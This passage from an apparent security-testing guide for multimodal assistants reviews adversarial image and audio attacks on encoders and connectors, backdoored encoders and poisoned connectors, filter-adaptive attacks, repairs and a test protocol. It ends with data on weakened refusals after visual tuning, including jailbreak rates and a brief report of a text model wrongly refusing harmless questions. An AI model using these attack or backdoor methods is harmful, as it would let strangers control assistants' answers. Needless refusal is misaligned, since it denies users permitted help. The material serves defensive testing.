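The caption scores use CIDEr, which scores a caption by the word sequences it shares with human-written ones and can exceed 100. The paper's abstract reports a 75.7% fall in visual question answering, which is the TextVQA result. The fall on VQAv2 was 45.2%. Mei and colleagues suggest that a model answering a question relies more on the question's words and less on the picture. They found that attention from output words to image tokens was slightly lower in question answering than in captioning (0.08 against 0.10 on average). Many VQAv2 questions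 also have yes-or-no answers, which a model can often guess. TextVQA, which requires the model to read text in the image, is closer to what the office assistant does.

With full white-box access, attacks through the whole model can be stronger than VEAttack. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, one such attack cut TextVQA accuracy to 0.0, while VEAttack cut it to 10.1, but the white-box attack took 38 hours and VEAttack took 7. White-box attacks also tend to work best on the task they were made for. Patterns that Mei and colleagues tuned to spoil VQAv2 answers left the same model's COCO caption score at 58.5, while VEAttack patterns, which were not tuned to any task, lowered it to 7.1. When a developer adds tasks without changing the encoder, a single weakness in the encoder can therefore affect the new tasks too.

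### Products with a different encoder

A customer who can only upload files usually doesn't know which encoder a product contains. An attack made on another encoder works only if it changes the features that the product's encoder produces, and if that change passes through the connector and the language model and alters the answer. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) separates these two conditions because either can fail.

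One experiment compared the most important fifth of a picture's patches across models. The overlap score is the number of patches in both selections divided by the number in either, so two random selections would score about 0.11. SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 0.156, barely above chance. LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 0.112, even though CLIP ViT-L/14 is LLaVA's own encoder. The patches that matter most to an encoder on its own are therefore a poor guide to the ones the assembled model relies on.

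Li and colleagues built MABA, an attack for the black-box case. They computed patterns on CLIP ViT-L/14 and tried them on seven open models, none of which uses that encoder. The patterns suppress the strongest differences between patches inside the encoder. A small trained network stands in for the unknown connector, and the patterns also push the picture's features, after they pass through this network, away from those of its correct caption. The test used 1,000 COCO pictures and 5,162 questions about them, with a budget of 16/255. GPT-4o scored how well each caption's meaning matched the reference captions, from 0 to 100. The last three rows show commercial models of that time.

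| Model | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (tuned for captions) | 77.3 | 56.1 | 57.9 | 40.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 63.7 | 16.4 | 48.0 | 31.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 82.0 | 43.0 | 81.5 | 60.2 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 73.9 | 26.7 | 76.1 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.5 | 26.9 | 81.0 | 52.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 79.6 | 29.9 | 80.2 | 54.9 |
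| InternVL3-8B | 79.8 | 27.2 | 79.5 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 42.1 | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| Claude 4.5 | 81.3 | 44.0 | 72.4 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0 | 39.1 | 79.7 | 57.9 |

Across the open models, accuracy fell from 82.7% to 68.7% on yes-or-no questions and from 58.3% to 35.1% on questions with numeric answers.

The test design favours the attacker in two ways. The budget of 16/255 is about 6% of the pixel range, and changes that large may be visible on the white background of an invoice. Li and colleagues also trained the stand-in connector on the same part of COCO they drew the test pictures from, and the attack uses each picture's reference caption. A real attacker can write a caption but usually won't have thousands of captioned pictures from the victim's collection.

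Even so, more than one method has worked against commercial models. Zhang and colleagues combined three CLIP encoders in one attack and report success rates for captions, as judged by another model, of 80.0% on GPT-4o, 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4, the newest of the three, was no more resistant than GPT-4o. With only one CLIP encoder and a nominal budget of 8/255 for pixel changes, their attack succeeded on 55.4% of pictures for LLaVA, 39.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% for InternVL3. The attack keeps the average change within that budget but allows larger changes in important areas, so these figures are not strictly comparable with tests that limit the change to every pixel.

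A larger language model barely helped. Li and colleagues found that the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, whose encoders are the same size, scored similarly under attack. This makes sense, since even a better language model bases its answer on the wrong features it receives from the encoder.

The InternVL3 models with a 6-billion-parameter encoder withstood MABA much better than those with a 304-million-parameter one, which suggests that a larger encoder helps. But the models with the larger encoder also have the largest language models, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not strictly control for this. They attribute the gain to the encoder because language-model size made little difference elsewhere. The result for MiniGPT-4 weakens the case that encoder size alone protects a model. Its encoder has about a billion parameters, more than those of most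 models in the table, yet its caption score fell by the largest proportion. The researchers note that its encoder closely resembles the one they attacked and that its developers trained very little of the model. Buyers should still test a model that has a large encoder.

### Encoders trained to resist attack

Developers can train an encoder on attacked pictures. FARE, the method in *Robust CLIP*, starts from the original encoder E and trains a copy E′ to reduce this quantity for each training picture x:

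max ‖E′(z) − E(x)‖², over all z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε

For each picture, training first searches within the budget ε for the altered version z whose features are furthest from the original encoder's features for the clean picture. It then adjusts the new encoder's weights to bring the two sets of features closer. As a result, altered pictures get nearly normal features. Clean pictures keep roughly the features they had before, so a developer can swap in the new encoder without retraining the connector or language model. Schlarmann and colleagues needed only two passes through ImageNet, a standard picture collection, and about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

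They tested the result inside LLaVA-1.5-7B with white-box attacks through the whole model.

| Encoder | COCO captions, clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| FARE trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 |
| FARE trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 27.6 | 10.9 |

The gain is large, but attacks at 4/255 still cut the better-defended model's caption score by 60%. On clean pictures, the encoder trained at 4/255 lowered the caption score by 11% and the score on TextVQA, which tests reading, by 26%. That is a large loss for an assistant that reads receipts. Schlarmann and colleagues claim full robustness only for the encoders trained at 4/255, and only against imperceptible targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one exact output, such as a web address.

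MABA reports much more favourable results. Under that attack, the caption score of the Robust-CLIP model fell only from 68.5 to 62.6, while that of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which has no such defence, fell from 82.0 to 43.0. Robust-LLaVA, which trains the connector together with a robust encoder, fell from 68.6 to 66.9. The difference in clean scores overstates how much the defence lowers performance, because LLaVA-OneVision is a newer model than the LLaVA-1.5 that Schlarmann and colleagues used. Their table is a better measure of that loss because only the encoder changes.

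Li and colleagues made their patterns on ordinary CLIP, which probably explains much of why the scores fell so little under attack. At a budget of 8/255, Mei and colleagues found that patterns made on ordinary CLIP hardly affected LLaVA-1.5-7B with the FARE encoder, lowering its COCO caption score from 102.4 to 100.4. Patterns made on the FARE encoder itself lowered the score to 48.6, and patterns made on TeCoA, an earlier robust version of CLIP, lowered it to 25.1. A test using only patterns from ordinary CLIP would therefore have missed almost all of the weakness, and even an attack on the model's own encoder produced only about 70% of the largest fall.

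Attacks made on robust encoders also work better against other models. MiniGPT-4's caption score fell from 96.7 to 55.2 under patterns made on ordinary CLIP, and to 8.9 under patterns made on FARE, a robust encoder. Mei and colleagues explain that ordinary CLIP has shallow flaws, which attacks exploit first, while a robust encoder lacks most of these flaws, so an attack has to disturb content that other encoders also depend on. This matters for products whose encoder is secret. An attacker who has the victim's exact encoder gains nothing from it, because a direct attack on ordinary CLIP was still stronger than a transferred one.

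Some strong encoders, though, are poor sources of patterns that transfer to other models. Patterns made on the encoders of Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2 badly degraded those two models' captions but barely affected any other model, even at 16/255. Mei and colleagues suggest that specialised training had made these encoders' features less similar to those of common public encoders. Further training may therefore help protect an encoder if the developer keeps its weights private, but anyone who obtains the weights can still attack it directly.

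### Backdoored encoders

Everything so far assumes that nobody has tampered with the encoder. A dishonest supplier could train a copy that gives normal features for ordinary pictures, but gives the features of a picture the supplier chose whenever a trigger appears, such as a small logo in the corner. FARE made a similar but harmless change with 0.2% of the original training effort, altering an encoder's response to selected inputs while keeping its ordinary features close enough that the rest of the stack still worked. A benchmark of ordinary pictures would not reveal a backdoor trained in the same way, just as clean inputs did not reveal the one that Wang and colleagues planted in a connector.

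If the developer freezes the encoder, the backdoor enters the product unchanged. Further training might weaken it, but the training pictures are unlikely to contain the trigger, so they wouldn't train the encoder to ignore it.

The tester first compares the encoder file's cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) with the one the original publisher gives. This detects a copy that someone else has altered, but not a backdoor the publisher planted. The tester can then search for a small patch that moves the features of many different pictures to nearly the same point. Finding one is only weak evidence of a backdoor, since clean encoders also have universal perturbations. The tester therefore has to run the same search on a trusted encoder of the same design and check whether the suspect encoder's patch is unusually small or effective by comparison. The search will miss any trigger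 it can't represent, such as a particular object or a slight change of colour across the whole picture.

### Speech encoders

Many small changes add up in sound as well. Ten seconds of speech at 16,000 samples a second contain 160,000 numbers, about as many as the 224-pixel picture. But the measured results for images don't carry over to audio, and Jain and colleagues found far fewer studies of audio.

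For audio, the tester should set the budget relative to the loudness of each part of the recording, rather than the maximum amplitude, and have people listen to the results. A change of 4/255 of the maximum amplitude is about 36 decibels below the loudest sound the file can hold. That fraction is hard to see in a picture, but in a recording it would be audible as hiss whenever the speaker pauses.

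The route a sound takes to the encoder can also affect whether an attack works. A recording attached to an email arrives almost unchanged, while a sound played near a microphone picks up echo and background noise, which may destroy a delicate adversarial pattern. The office assistant accepts both, so it needs one test with files and another with a loudspeaker in a real room. The score should count wrong words separately from wrong meanings, because one missed "not" can matter more than ten misspelt names.

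### Whether a second encoder helps

Some multimodal models run each picture through two image encoders and pass both sets of features to the language model. The low overlap between SigLIP and CLIP suggests that a pattern made to fool one will often leave the other partly working. The language model then receives one false set of features and one that is at least partly correct. Which set it relies on depends on its training, which probably included no such conflicts.

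An attacker who knows both encoders can make one pattern that targets them together, as Zhang and colleagues did with three versions of CLIP. Misleading both within a single perturbation limit is harder, but not necessarily much harder. A second encoder also adds another file that an attacker could tamper with. It should therefore help most against an attacker who knows only one encoder, and it may harm a stack whose language model relies on whichever features are most prominent.

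A tester with access to the parts can check whether a second image encoder makes a particular product easier or harder to attack by feeding the two encoders different pictures. The tester gives both the clean picture, then attacks only the first, then only the second, and then both. The second encoder has added a weakness if attacking either one alone changes the answer, and protection if the answer changes only when both are attacked. A speech encoder cannot correct a misread picture unless the user happens to describe the picture aloud, because it handles a different kind of input.

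### A test protocol

The tester needs the exact encoder file the product loads, the code that prepares the encoder's inputs and several hundred pictures of the kind users send. Users of the office assistant send receipts, invoices and screenshots, not the everyday scenes in COCO.

1. Measure clean accuracy on the same pictures that the attack will use.
2. Check the attack on a public model with known results. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with ordinary CLIP, a strong attack at 4/255 should bring the COCO caption score from about 115 to below 10.
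3. Attack the encoder alone at several budgets, for example from 1/255 to 16/255, and also with a visible sticker. Record the change in the features, the change after the connector and the change in the answer.
4. Attack through the whole model. To save time, follow Schlarmann and colleagues, who run a cheap attack first and reserve the expensive one for pictures that survive it.
5. Add patterns made on other encoders, including robust ones, and count a picture as broken if any attack breaks it.
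6. Save the altered pictures as ordinary files and send them through the upload route, since compression and resizing may remove a pattern or leave it intact.
7. Repeat the test with random noise of the same size and with an ordinary sticker, as controls.

A model can score well because the attack was weak. Mei and colleagues compared three ways of measuring the difference between clean and attacked features, keeping everything else the same. At 2/255, the caption score of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 115.5 to 10.8 with cosine similarity, the measure they chose, but only to 46.9 with Euclidean distance and 70.0 with Kullback-Leibler divergence. A tester who had tried only the last would have reported that the model keeps 60% of its score. The choice of target also matters. An attack on CLIP's summary vector, which describes the whole picture and isn't used by LLaVA, left the score at 43.6.

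Testing at a single perturbation budget hides differences between encoders, so a report should show scores across the full range of budgets. At 2/255, the two FARE encoders look almost equal, with caption scores of 53.6 and 57.1, but at 4/255 they score 31.0 and 40.9.

The control matters most when testing stickers. Iablochnikov and Rogachev (2024), in *Attacks on Multimodal Models*, trained a patch on a CLIP encoder to make pictures register as "cake". When they tested it on SigLIP, "cake" was among the top five labels for 88.7% of pictures with the trained patch and 88.2% with an ordinary sticker of a cake. It was the top label for 20.7% and 15.1% respectively, so most of the apparent attack was the encoder correctly recognising a cake.

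The metric can even improve when an attack makes the output worse. When Li and colleagues ran an older attack on MiniCPM-o, the model's CIDEr score rose from 47.6 to 57.8, while its score for meaning fell from 79.6 to 61.3. CIDEr depends on wording, and the captions produced under attack apparently happened to be phrased more like the references.

With only 500 pictures and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so a two-point difference between encoders could easily be due to chance. The accuracy measured under any attack is also only an upper limit on the accuracy under the best possible attack, because someone may later find a better one.

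Caption scores also miss errors in reading a document's details, the failure an office would care about most. A model that describes an attacked photograph as "an invoice on a desk" gets full marks for the caption even if it misreads the total. The tester should ask the model the questions that employees ask and compare its answers with the original document.

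## Testing the connector

A tester needs to find out whether the connector amplifies the changes that an altered image causes in the encoder's features, and whether the developer can trust the connector's weights, which often come from a third party. These questions need separate tests, because a connector that doesn't amplify the changes may still contain a backdoor.

### Attacking before and after the connector

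Comparing two products can't show whether a connector amplifies disturbances, since the products usually differ in encoder and language model too. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models*, therefore ran two attacks on the same model. One looks for an altered picture x′ that moves the encoder's output as far as possible, and the other for a picture that moves the connector's output as far as possible:

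Encoder attack: maximise the average of (E(x′) − E(x))²

Connector attack: maximise the average of (C(E(x′)) − C(E(x)))²

Each average covers all the numbers in the output. Both attacks change only pixels, and the altered pictures go through the whole model. In the example where the connector doubles one feature and halves another, the encoder attack gives both features equal weight, while the connector attack concentrates on the doubled one. If the connector attack lowers accuracy more, the connector has weak directions like the doubled feature, and the model's answers depend on them.

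The experiment used 2,000 questions from VQAv2 and 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each run was repeated five times. InstructBLIP's connector is a Q-Former, which compresses each picture into 32 vectors, while LLaVA-1.5 uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which keeps all 576 vectors from the image encoder.

| Model | Language model | Clean | Encoder attack | Connector attack | Difference |
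|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-XL | Flan-T5 | 72.4 | 43.5 | 34.2 | −9.4 |
| InstructBLIP-XXL | Flan-T5 | 71.9 | 43.6 | 31.0 | −12.6 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | Vicuna | 75.5 | 44.9 | 41.5 | −3.5 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | Vicuna | 68.2 | 42.0 | 37.0 | −5.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna | 77.3 | 69.3 | 71.2 | +1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Vicuna | 78.6 | 70.6 | 72.9 | +2.4 |

Attacking the connector always helped the attacker when it was a Q-Former and never when it was an MLP. A second method, C&W, penalises the overall size of the change instead of capping the change to each pixel. C&W widened the gap on InstructBLIP-XXL, where the encoder attack left 41.5% and the connector attack left 11.5%.

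The four InstructBLIP models have the same connector design, yet the connector attack gained two to three times as much on the Flan-T5 versions as on the Vicuna ones. The difference therefore comes from the connector's trained weights, how the language model processes the connector's output, or both. The encoder attack accounts for about 28 of the 41 points that InstructBLIP-XXL lost under PGD, so a better connector would not have prevented most of the loss.

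### When the attacker lacks the exact connector

An outsider may know a connector's design without having its weights. In their grey-box tests, Zhang, Xie and colleagues gave the attacker the encoder, and the attacker trained a stand-in connector with a different language model, much as MABA uses a stand-in. Average accuracy across the four InstructBLIP models was 43.5% under the encoder attack, 40.4% with one stand-in, 38.2% with three stand-ins together, and 35.9% under the attack on the exact connector. Under C&W, using a stand-in gained little over the encoder attack, lowering InstructBLIP-XXL's accuracy to 39.5%, only two points further.

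The worst figures therefore apply to attackers who have the connector file, which anyone can download for an open model. The white-box attack's 20 steps probably weren't enough to find the most damaging images. On InstructBLIP-7B, the PGD attack was stronger with a connector borrowed from the 13B version than with the model's own (39.8% against 41.5%), yet an attacker with the exact weights should do at least as well as one with a substitute.

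Attackers don't always have to train a stand-in. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, used a published Q-Former from its first training stage, before it was connected to a language model. They report that their adversarial images outperformed encoder-only attacks and also worked on Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models. A refined version changes the answer to one question, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat, while keeping answers about the rest of the scene correct. A similar attack on an invoice could change only the total the model reports, which would barely affect its average score on general questions.

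### Whether to avoid compressing connectors

Zhang, Xie and colleagues recommend uncompressed connectors where security matters. A Q-Former passes on far fewer visual tokens than an MLP, so they tested whether the number of tokens explains the difference. They averaged neighbouring tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B to cut the number from 576 to 144 and then to 36, which is almost as few as a Q-Former has. With 36 tokens, accuracy was 73.1% on clean pictures, 66.7% under the encoder attack and 67.3% under the connector attack, so the connector attack still had no advantage.

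This control shows that a small token count is not the whole explanation. It also supports their advice to pool an MLP's output when computing power is limited. Pooling lowered clean accuracy on general questions by 4.2 points, but averaging 16 neighbouring patches would probably reduce accuracy more when the model has to read the small print on an invoice.

The broader advice has weaker support. The study covers two model families with different encoders. Comparing attacks within each model controls for that difference when measuring what each connector adds, but it can't show that LLaVA's MLP is why LLaVA lost less accuracy overall. InstructBLIP's Q-Former also takes the user's question as input, so the connector attack had information that the encoder attack lacked.

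The researchers acknowledge that their attacks were basic, which may partly explain LLaVA's good scores. VEAttack, which targets the features' direction instead of squared distance, lowered VQAv2 scores far more with a quarter of the budget, averaged over OpenFlamingo and two LLaVA-1.5 models. These results don't show whether a stronger attack on the MLP would also beat a stronger attack on the encoder.

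The MABA results also count against a simple rule linking connector type to robustness, because two models with nearly the same compressing connector behaved very differently under attack. BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 both have a Q-Former and the same encoder, yet among the seven open models, BLIP-2 lost the smallest share of its caption score and MiniGPT-4 the largest. *Connector-S* (2025), a survey of connectors, notes that MiniGPT-4 reuses a frozen Q-Former and adds a linear layer.

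Newer connectors don't all fit the two categories. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) describes a resampler in Idefics2 that, like a Q-Former, reduces any picture to a fixed number of vectors. Qwen2.5-VL merges each group of four neighbouring patches and passes the result through an MLP. Zhang, Xie and colleagues call a connector compressed only if its output length is fixed, so Qwen2.5-VL's connector counts as uncompressed even though it cuts the number of positions by three quarters. They tested neither design, so a developer who uses one should run the comparison on it.

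### Dropping visual tokens after the connector

Some systems save computation by discarding visual tokens inside the language model, which differs from pooling. They rank the tokens by how much attention each receives from the question's words, then keep only the top share. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, added random noise to pictures and found that it reduced the accuracy of LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL more when the system discarded tokens. The loss grew as the system kept fewer tokens.

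They then fed the noisy picture to the model but forced it to keep the tokens it would have chosen for the clean picture. Accuracy returned almost to the clean level. The noise had left most of the content intact and mainly changed the token ranking, so the system threw away tokens it needed.

Their attack exploits this ranking and causes failures that disappear when token dropping is turned off. On their measure of compression-specific failures, it scored 47.61% on average, against 2.36% for earlier attacks. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) studies the same weakness in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, so the problem is not confined to old models. It assumes an attacker who has access only to the encoder.

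A server may drop more tokens when it is busy. A picture that passes a test on an idle machine, with every token kept, could therefore cause a failure under heavy load. The test should cover every token setting the server can use, including the lowest.

### A poisoned connector between clean parts

LLaVA-1.5's connector shows how small a part an attacker needs to control. It computes

C(z) = W₂ σ(W₁z + b₁) + b₂

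where z holds the features of one patch, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants. W₁ has 1,024 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 weights, W₂ has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216, and the constants add 8,192, which gives the total of about 21 million. That is 0.3% of a language model with 7 billion parameters and, at two bytes per weight, a file of about 42 megabytes.

Wang and colleagues studied an attacker who publishes only the connector. The victim combines it with a clean encoder and a clean language model and keeps both frozen. The attacker has trained the connector on 450 ordinary examples and 50 poisoned ones, and the poisoned ones are all variants of a single picture, recording or text. The connector maps these variants to a small region of its output space, and the language model responds to anything in that region with a sentence the attacker chose. To trigger the backdoor,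 the attacker alters an ordinary input until the connector maps it into the same region.

Of the three research models in the study, PandaGPT and NExT-GPT send several kinds of input through an MLP connector, while ChatBridge uses a query-based connector. The table gives the percentage of altered inputs that produced the complete sentence.

| Model | Poisoned with | Picture, budget 8/255 | Picture, budget 32/255 | Audio, budget 0.1 |
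|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | pictures | 92.5 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| PandaGPT | audio | 1.5 | 74.5 | 99.8 |
| PandaGPT | text | 14.5 | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| NExT-GPT | pictures | 83.0 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| NExT-GPT | audio | 10.0 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| NExT-GPT | text | 33.0 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| ChatBridge | pictures | 73.0 | 100.0 | 61.0 |
| ChatBridge | audio | 7.0 | 89.0 | 100.0 |

When the attacker used the same kind of input that had carried the poison, success at the largest budgets was at least 99.5% on all three models. It peaked at 99.9% on PandaGPT and NExT-GPT (counting text inputs, which the table omits) and at 100% on ChatBridge. When the attacker used a different kind of input, success exceeded 95% in nine of the twelve combinations on PandaGPT and NExT-GPT. Disabling audio uploads would therefore not protect a developer from a connector poisoned with audio.

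These cross-modal figures depend on large changes. A budget of 32/255 is about an eighth of the pixel range, which people would often notice. At 8/255, altered pictures rarely triggered poison planted with audio or text. Only the picture results describe files that somebody could upload, because the researchers changed audio after it was converted into features and text inside the encoder's numerical representation, where the result may not correspond to any real sentence.

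The poison also accounts for only part of the headline success rate. Wang and colleagues ran PGD on PandaGPT with a clean connector and got the chosen sentence from 81.5% of pictures, 98.5% of audio inputs and 99.2% of text inputs. The language model was clean with either connector, and it produces the sentence whenever it receives the right vectors. Poisoning makes those vectors easier to produce from a picture. It also lets the attacker prepare everything in advance on his own copies, while the researchers treat the PGD baseline as needing repeated feedback from the running model.

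The office assistant has separate connectors for pictures and speech, so recordings would never pass through a poisoned image connector. If the developer replaced both with one shared connector to save memory, a single poisoned file would affect every picture and recording.

### Why clean tests miss it

None of the unaltered inputs triggered the backdoor in PandaGPT, and poisoning reduced ordinary performance by at most 1.4%. Accuracy tests use ordinary inputs, whose features stay outside the poisoned region. The researchers also trained the poisoned connector to keep its output on ordinary inputs close to the clean version's.

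Harmless training can have the same selective effect, giving a connector a new behaviour from little data without any loss on a general benchmark. Lee and colleagues trained GLM-5.2's connector on 1,000 examples of judging visual similarity. Accuracy on that task rose from 57.8% to 84.4%, while pooled accuracy on 13 other visual tasks didn't fall.

Two sets of weights can have a high cosine similarity and still differ by a sizable amount. The poisoned connectors had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their clean counterparts, yet Wang and colleagues measured relative weight changes of 6% to 24%. These figures are consistent, because if two sets of weights have about the same overall size, the relative change between them is √(2(1 − similarity)), and a similarity of 0.97 gives √0.06, or about 24%. Testers don't need a similarity score, because computing one requires a trusted copy of the connector,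 and with a trusted copy they can compare hashes instead.

Output probabilities can show signs of a backdoor even when the model's answers look normal. *ProjLens* (2026) studied backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B's connector, including one that makes the model refuse to answer when a trigger appears. On clean pictures the model never refused, but the backdoor had raised its normalised probability of refusing from 13.3% to 50.9%. For a backdoor that appends a sentence, the rise was only from 0.6% to 4.7%. This check works only for responses the tester thinks to look for, and it requires a trusted connector for comparison.

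### Repairing a suspect connector

Wang and colleagues tried to repair PandaGPT's image-poisoned connector with fine-tuning, which continues training on clean data, and with fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that seem inactive or suspicious. They measured ordinary performance with SPICE, which scores captions on the objects, attributes and relations they mention. The SPICE score was 0.185 before any repair.

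| Repair | SPICE | Success with pictures | With audio | With text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 0.188 | 98.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Fine-tuning, 20 epochs | 0.188 | 81.0% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Pruning 30% | 0.171 | 96.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Pruning 40% | 0.165 | 4.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

Fine-tuning hardly helped, presumably because clean examples never reach the poisoned region, so training on them doesn't change it. It raised the caption score slightly, which could persuade a developer that the connector was safe. Pruning 40% disabled most of the attack but lowered the caption score by 11%. Some developers might accept that loss, but the attack's remaining success rates are too high for a product that accepts files from strangers.

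Some upload filters worked better, but only until the attacker adapted to them. JPEG compression at quality 75 and moderate blurring each cut success with pictures to zero, but success returned to 93.0% and 97.5%, respectively, when the attacker prepared pictures with the same filter in mind. Reducing colour depth to 6 bits per channel made no difference even before the attacker adapted.

A developer who has the connector's weights from before the suspect training can try a more precise repair. *ProjLens* uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between the old and new weights into components, each of which links one direction in the input to one in the output. Removing the largest component from the second layer raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 6.0% to 65.6% for the refusal backdoor. For the backdoor that appends a sentence, it slightly lowered the caption score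 on triggered pictures, from 0.37 to 0.33, compared with 0.92 on clean pictures. The method is promising for some backdoors but doesn't work on all of them, and a buyer who has only the supplier's finished file can't use it.

### Training the connector oneself

Developers who train a new connector avoid the risk that a dishonest supplier has tampered with it. If they keep the weights private, attackers also won't have the exact copy that made the strongest attacks on InstructBLIP possible, but they can still attack the public encoder or train a substitute.

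The new connector must start from random weights to have this effect. Training a downloaded connector further is fine-tuning, which left at least 81% of the attacks working after 20 epochs. Lee and colleagues used an intermediate method for their 50-million-parameter connector. They took a connector that already worked with another language model, fitted a linear map between the two models' word representations, and then trained further on 131,072 conversations about pictures. This method is a sensible way to save computation if the source connector is trustworthy. A developer who doubts the source shouldn't rely on it, because we don't know whether a backdoor would survive the conversion.

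A developer who trains the connector has to place some of the trust in the data instead of the supplier. In *ProjLens*, the attacker contributed examples to the connector's training data without editing the weights. With one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, four backdoors worked on 82% to 98% of pictures containing the trigger. Accuracy on clean examples from the refusal dataset rose from 57.9% to 66.7%, because the connector had also learned the legitimate task. But that is a large share of poisoned data for an outsider to supply, and two smaller triggers, a patch and a local area of noise, worked on only 1.5% and 7.7% of pictures. General benchmarks would also have given some warning of the backdoor that removed the model's safety behaviour, because accuracy on POPE, a test of whether the model invents objects, fell from 80.2% to 62.5%.

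A developer who trains a connector should record the source of every example and a checksum of each picture, as Lee and colleagues did. The developer should then retest the whole assistant, because a new connector can change how the language model behaves even if the model itself hasn't changed.

### Choosing, tracing and testing a connector

The compression study and the poisoned-connector study favour different designs in places, but their results don't conflict because the first measures how an untampered connector responds to perturbed images and the second measures what a dishonest supplier can hide. An MLP gave attackers no extra help in the first study, but PandaGPT and NExT-GPT, which were easier to attack across input types in the second, both use one. ChatBridge's query-based connector resisted somewhat better, although the attack ran for 12,000 steps on it and only 500 on the others.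 The before-and-after comparison would not find a backdoor, because it pushes features away from their normal values in any direction that works, and nothing steers them toward the poisoned region.

For the office assistant, an MLP with little or no pooling is a reasonable first choice. It keeps more detail for reading documents, and the available evidence on amplification, though thin, is in its favour. The developer should then work through these steps:

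1. Establish who trained the connector, on what data, and for which versions of the encoder and language model. Compare the file's hash with the publisher's. Signed weights and provenance records make this easier to prove later. If nobody can identify the trainer, train a new connector from random weights.
2. Keep a copy of the weights before every training stage, so that a later investigator can isolate what each stage changed.
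3. Attack the encoder's output, then the connector's, then a weighted mixture of both. With two stand-in connectors, a mixture lowered InstructBLIP's average to 37.7%, against 39.5% for the connector attack alone. Try direction as well as squared distance as the attack's target, and use far more than 20 steps.
4. Ask the same questions without the picture. In GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, pictures added 21.0 points on MMMU-Pro, and severe random noise removed 21.4 points on most of the same questions. The noisy pictures had therefore become about as useful as no picture, which the remaining accuracy alone would not have revealed.
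5. Check what information survives the connector. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the connector's output to distinguish an object from its background, and the language model's 78 layers added almost nothing to its accuracy. For receipts, the equivalent test is whether a classifier can recover the digits.
6. Run a second connector, trained from scratch on trusted data, beside the supplied one. Compare their outputs on clean, noisy and attacked inputs, and compare the probability of refusals, web addresses and other responses an attacker might want.
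7. Repeat the tests for every kind of input that shares the connector and for every token-dropping setting.

In step 6, the tester should also check whether the differences between the two connectors' outputs point in nearly the same direction for every picture. *ProjLens* found such a shift after poisoning, and for the refusal backdoor it corresponded to words such as "I" and "m", the start of "I'm sorry". Honest training may also produce a shared shift, so finding one justifies closer inspection but doesn't prove tampering.

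Finding a picture that forces a chosen sentence doesn't prove that the connector contains a backdoor, since PGD could make most pictures do this even with a clean connector. A failed search doesn't prove that the connector is clean either, because the poisoned region may be too small to find without knowing the target. A developer who can neither trace the connector's origin nor afford to replace it should assume that a stranger's picture can control the assistant's answer, and should require the employee's confirmation before the assistant sends or pays anything.

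## Measuring what multi-task training changed

Even with a sound encoder and a clean connector, a stack can behave worse than the text model it came from, because multi-task training usually changes the language model too. After the office assistant's developer trains it on photographs and receipts, it may answer typed requests that the text-only version refused. It can also read a request printed in a photograph, which the old version couldn't receive. A faint pattern in a picture may mislead it more easily than before, or less. These changes have different causes and remedies, so the developer can't tell what to repair by comparing a single safety score from before and after the upgrade.

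### Weaker refusals of typed requests

Developers normally train a text model to refuse harmful requests before they attach an image encoder. Visual instruction tuning then changes the language model's weights. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) tested whether models still refuse these requests after this tuning. They sent the same text-only prompts to LLaVA-1.5 and to Vicuna, the text model it is built on. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model answered.

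| Model | Harmful requests | Harmful requests with a simple jailbreak | Unsafe XSTest questions | Harmless XSTest questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.3 | 69.4 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.5 | 78.3 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, cleaned data | 5.8 | 73.3 | 22.5 | 83.1 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.4 | 49.8 | 5.5 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.1 | 74.2 | 10.0 | 85.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, cleaned data | 1.7 | 63.5 | 6.5 | 83.2 |

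XSTest mixes unsafe questions with harmless ones that sound unsafe, such as how to shoot a photo. LLaVA answered more questions of both kinds than Vicuna, including harmless ones that Vicuna had wrongly refused.

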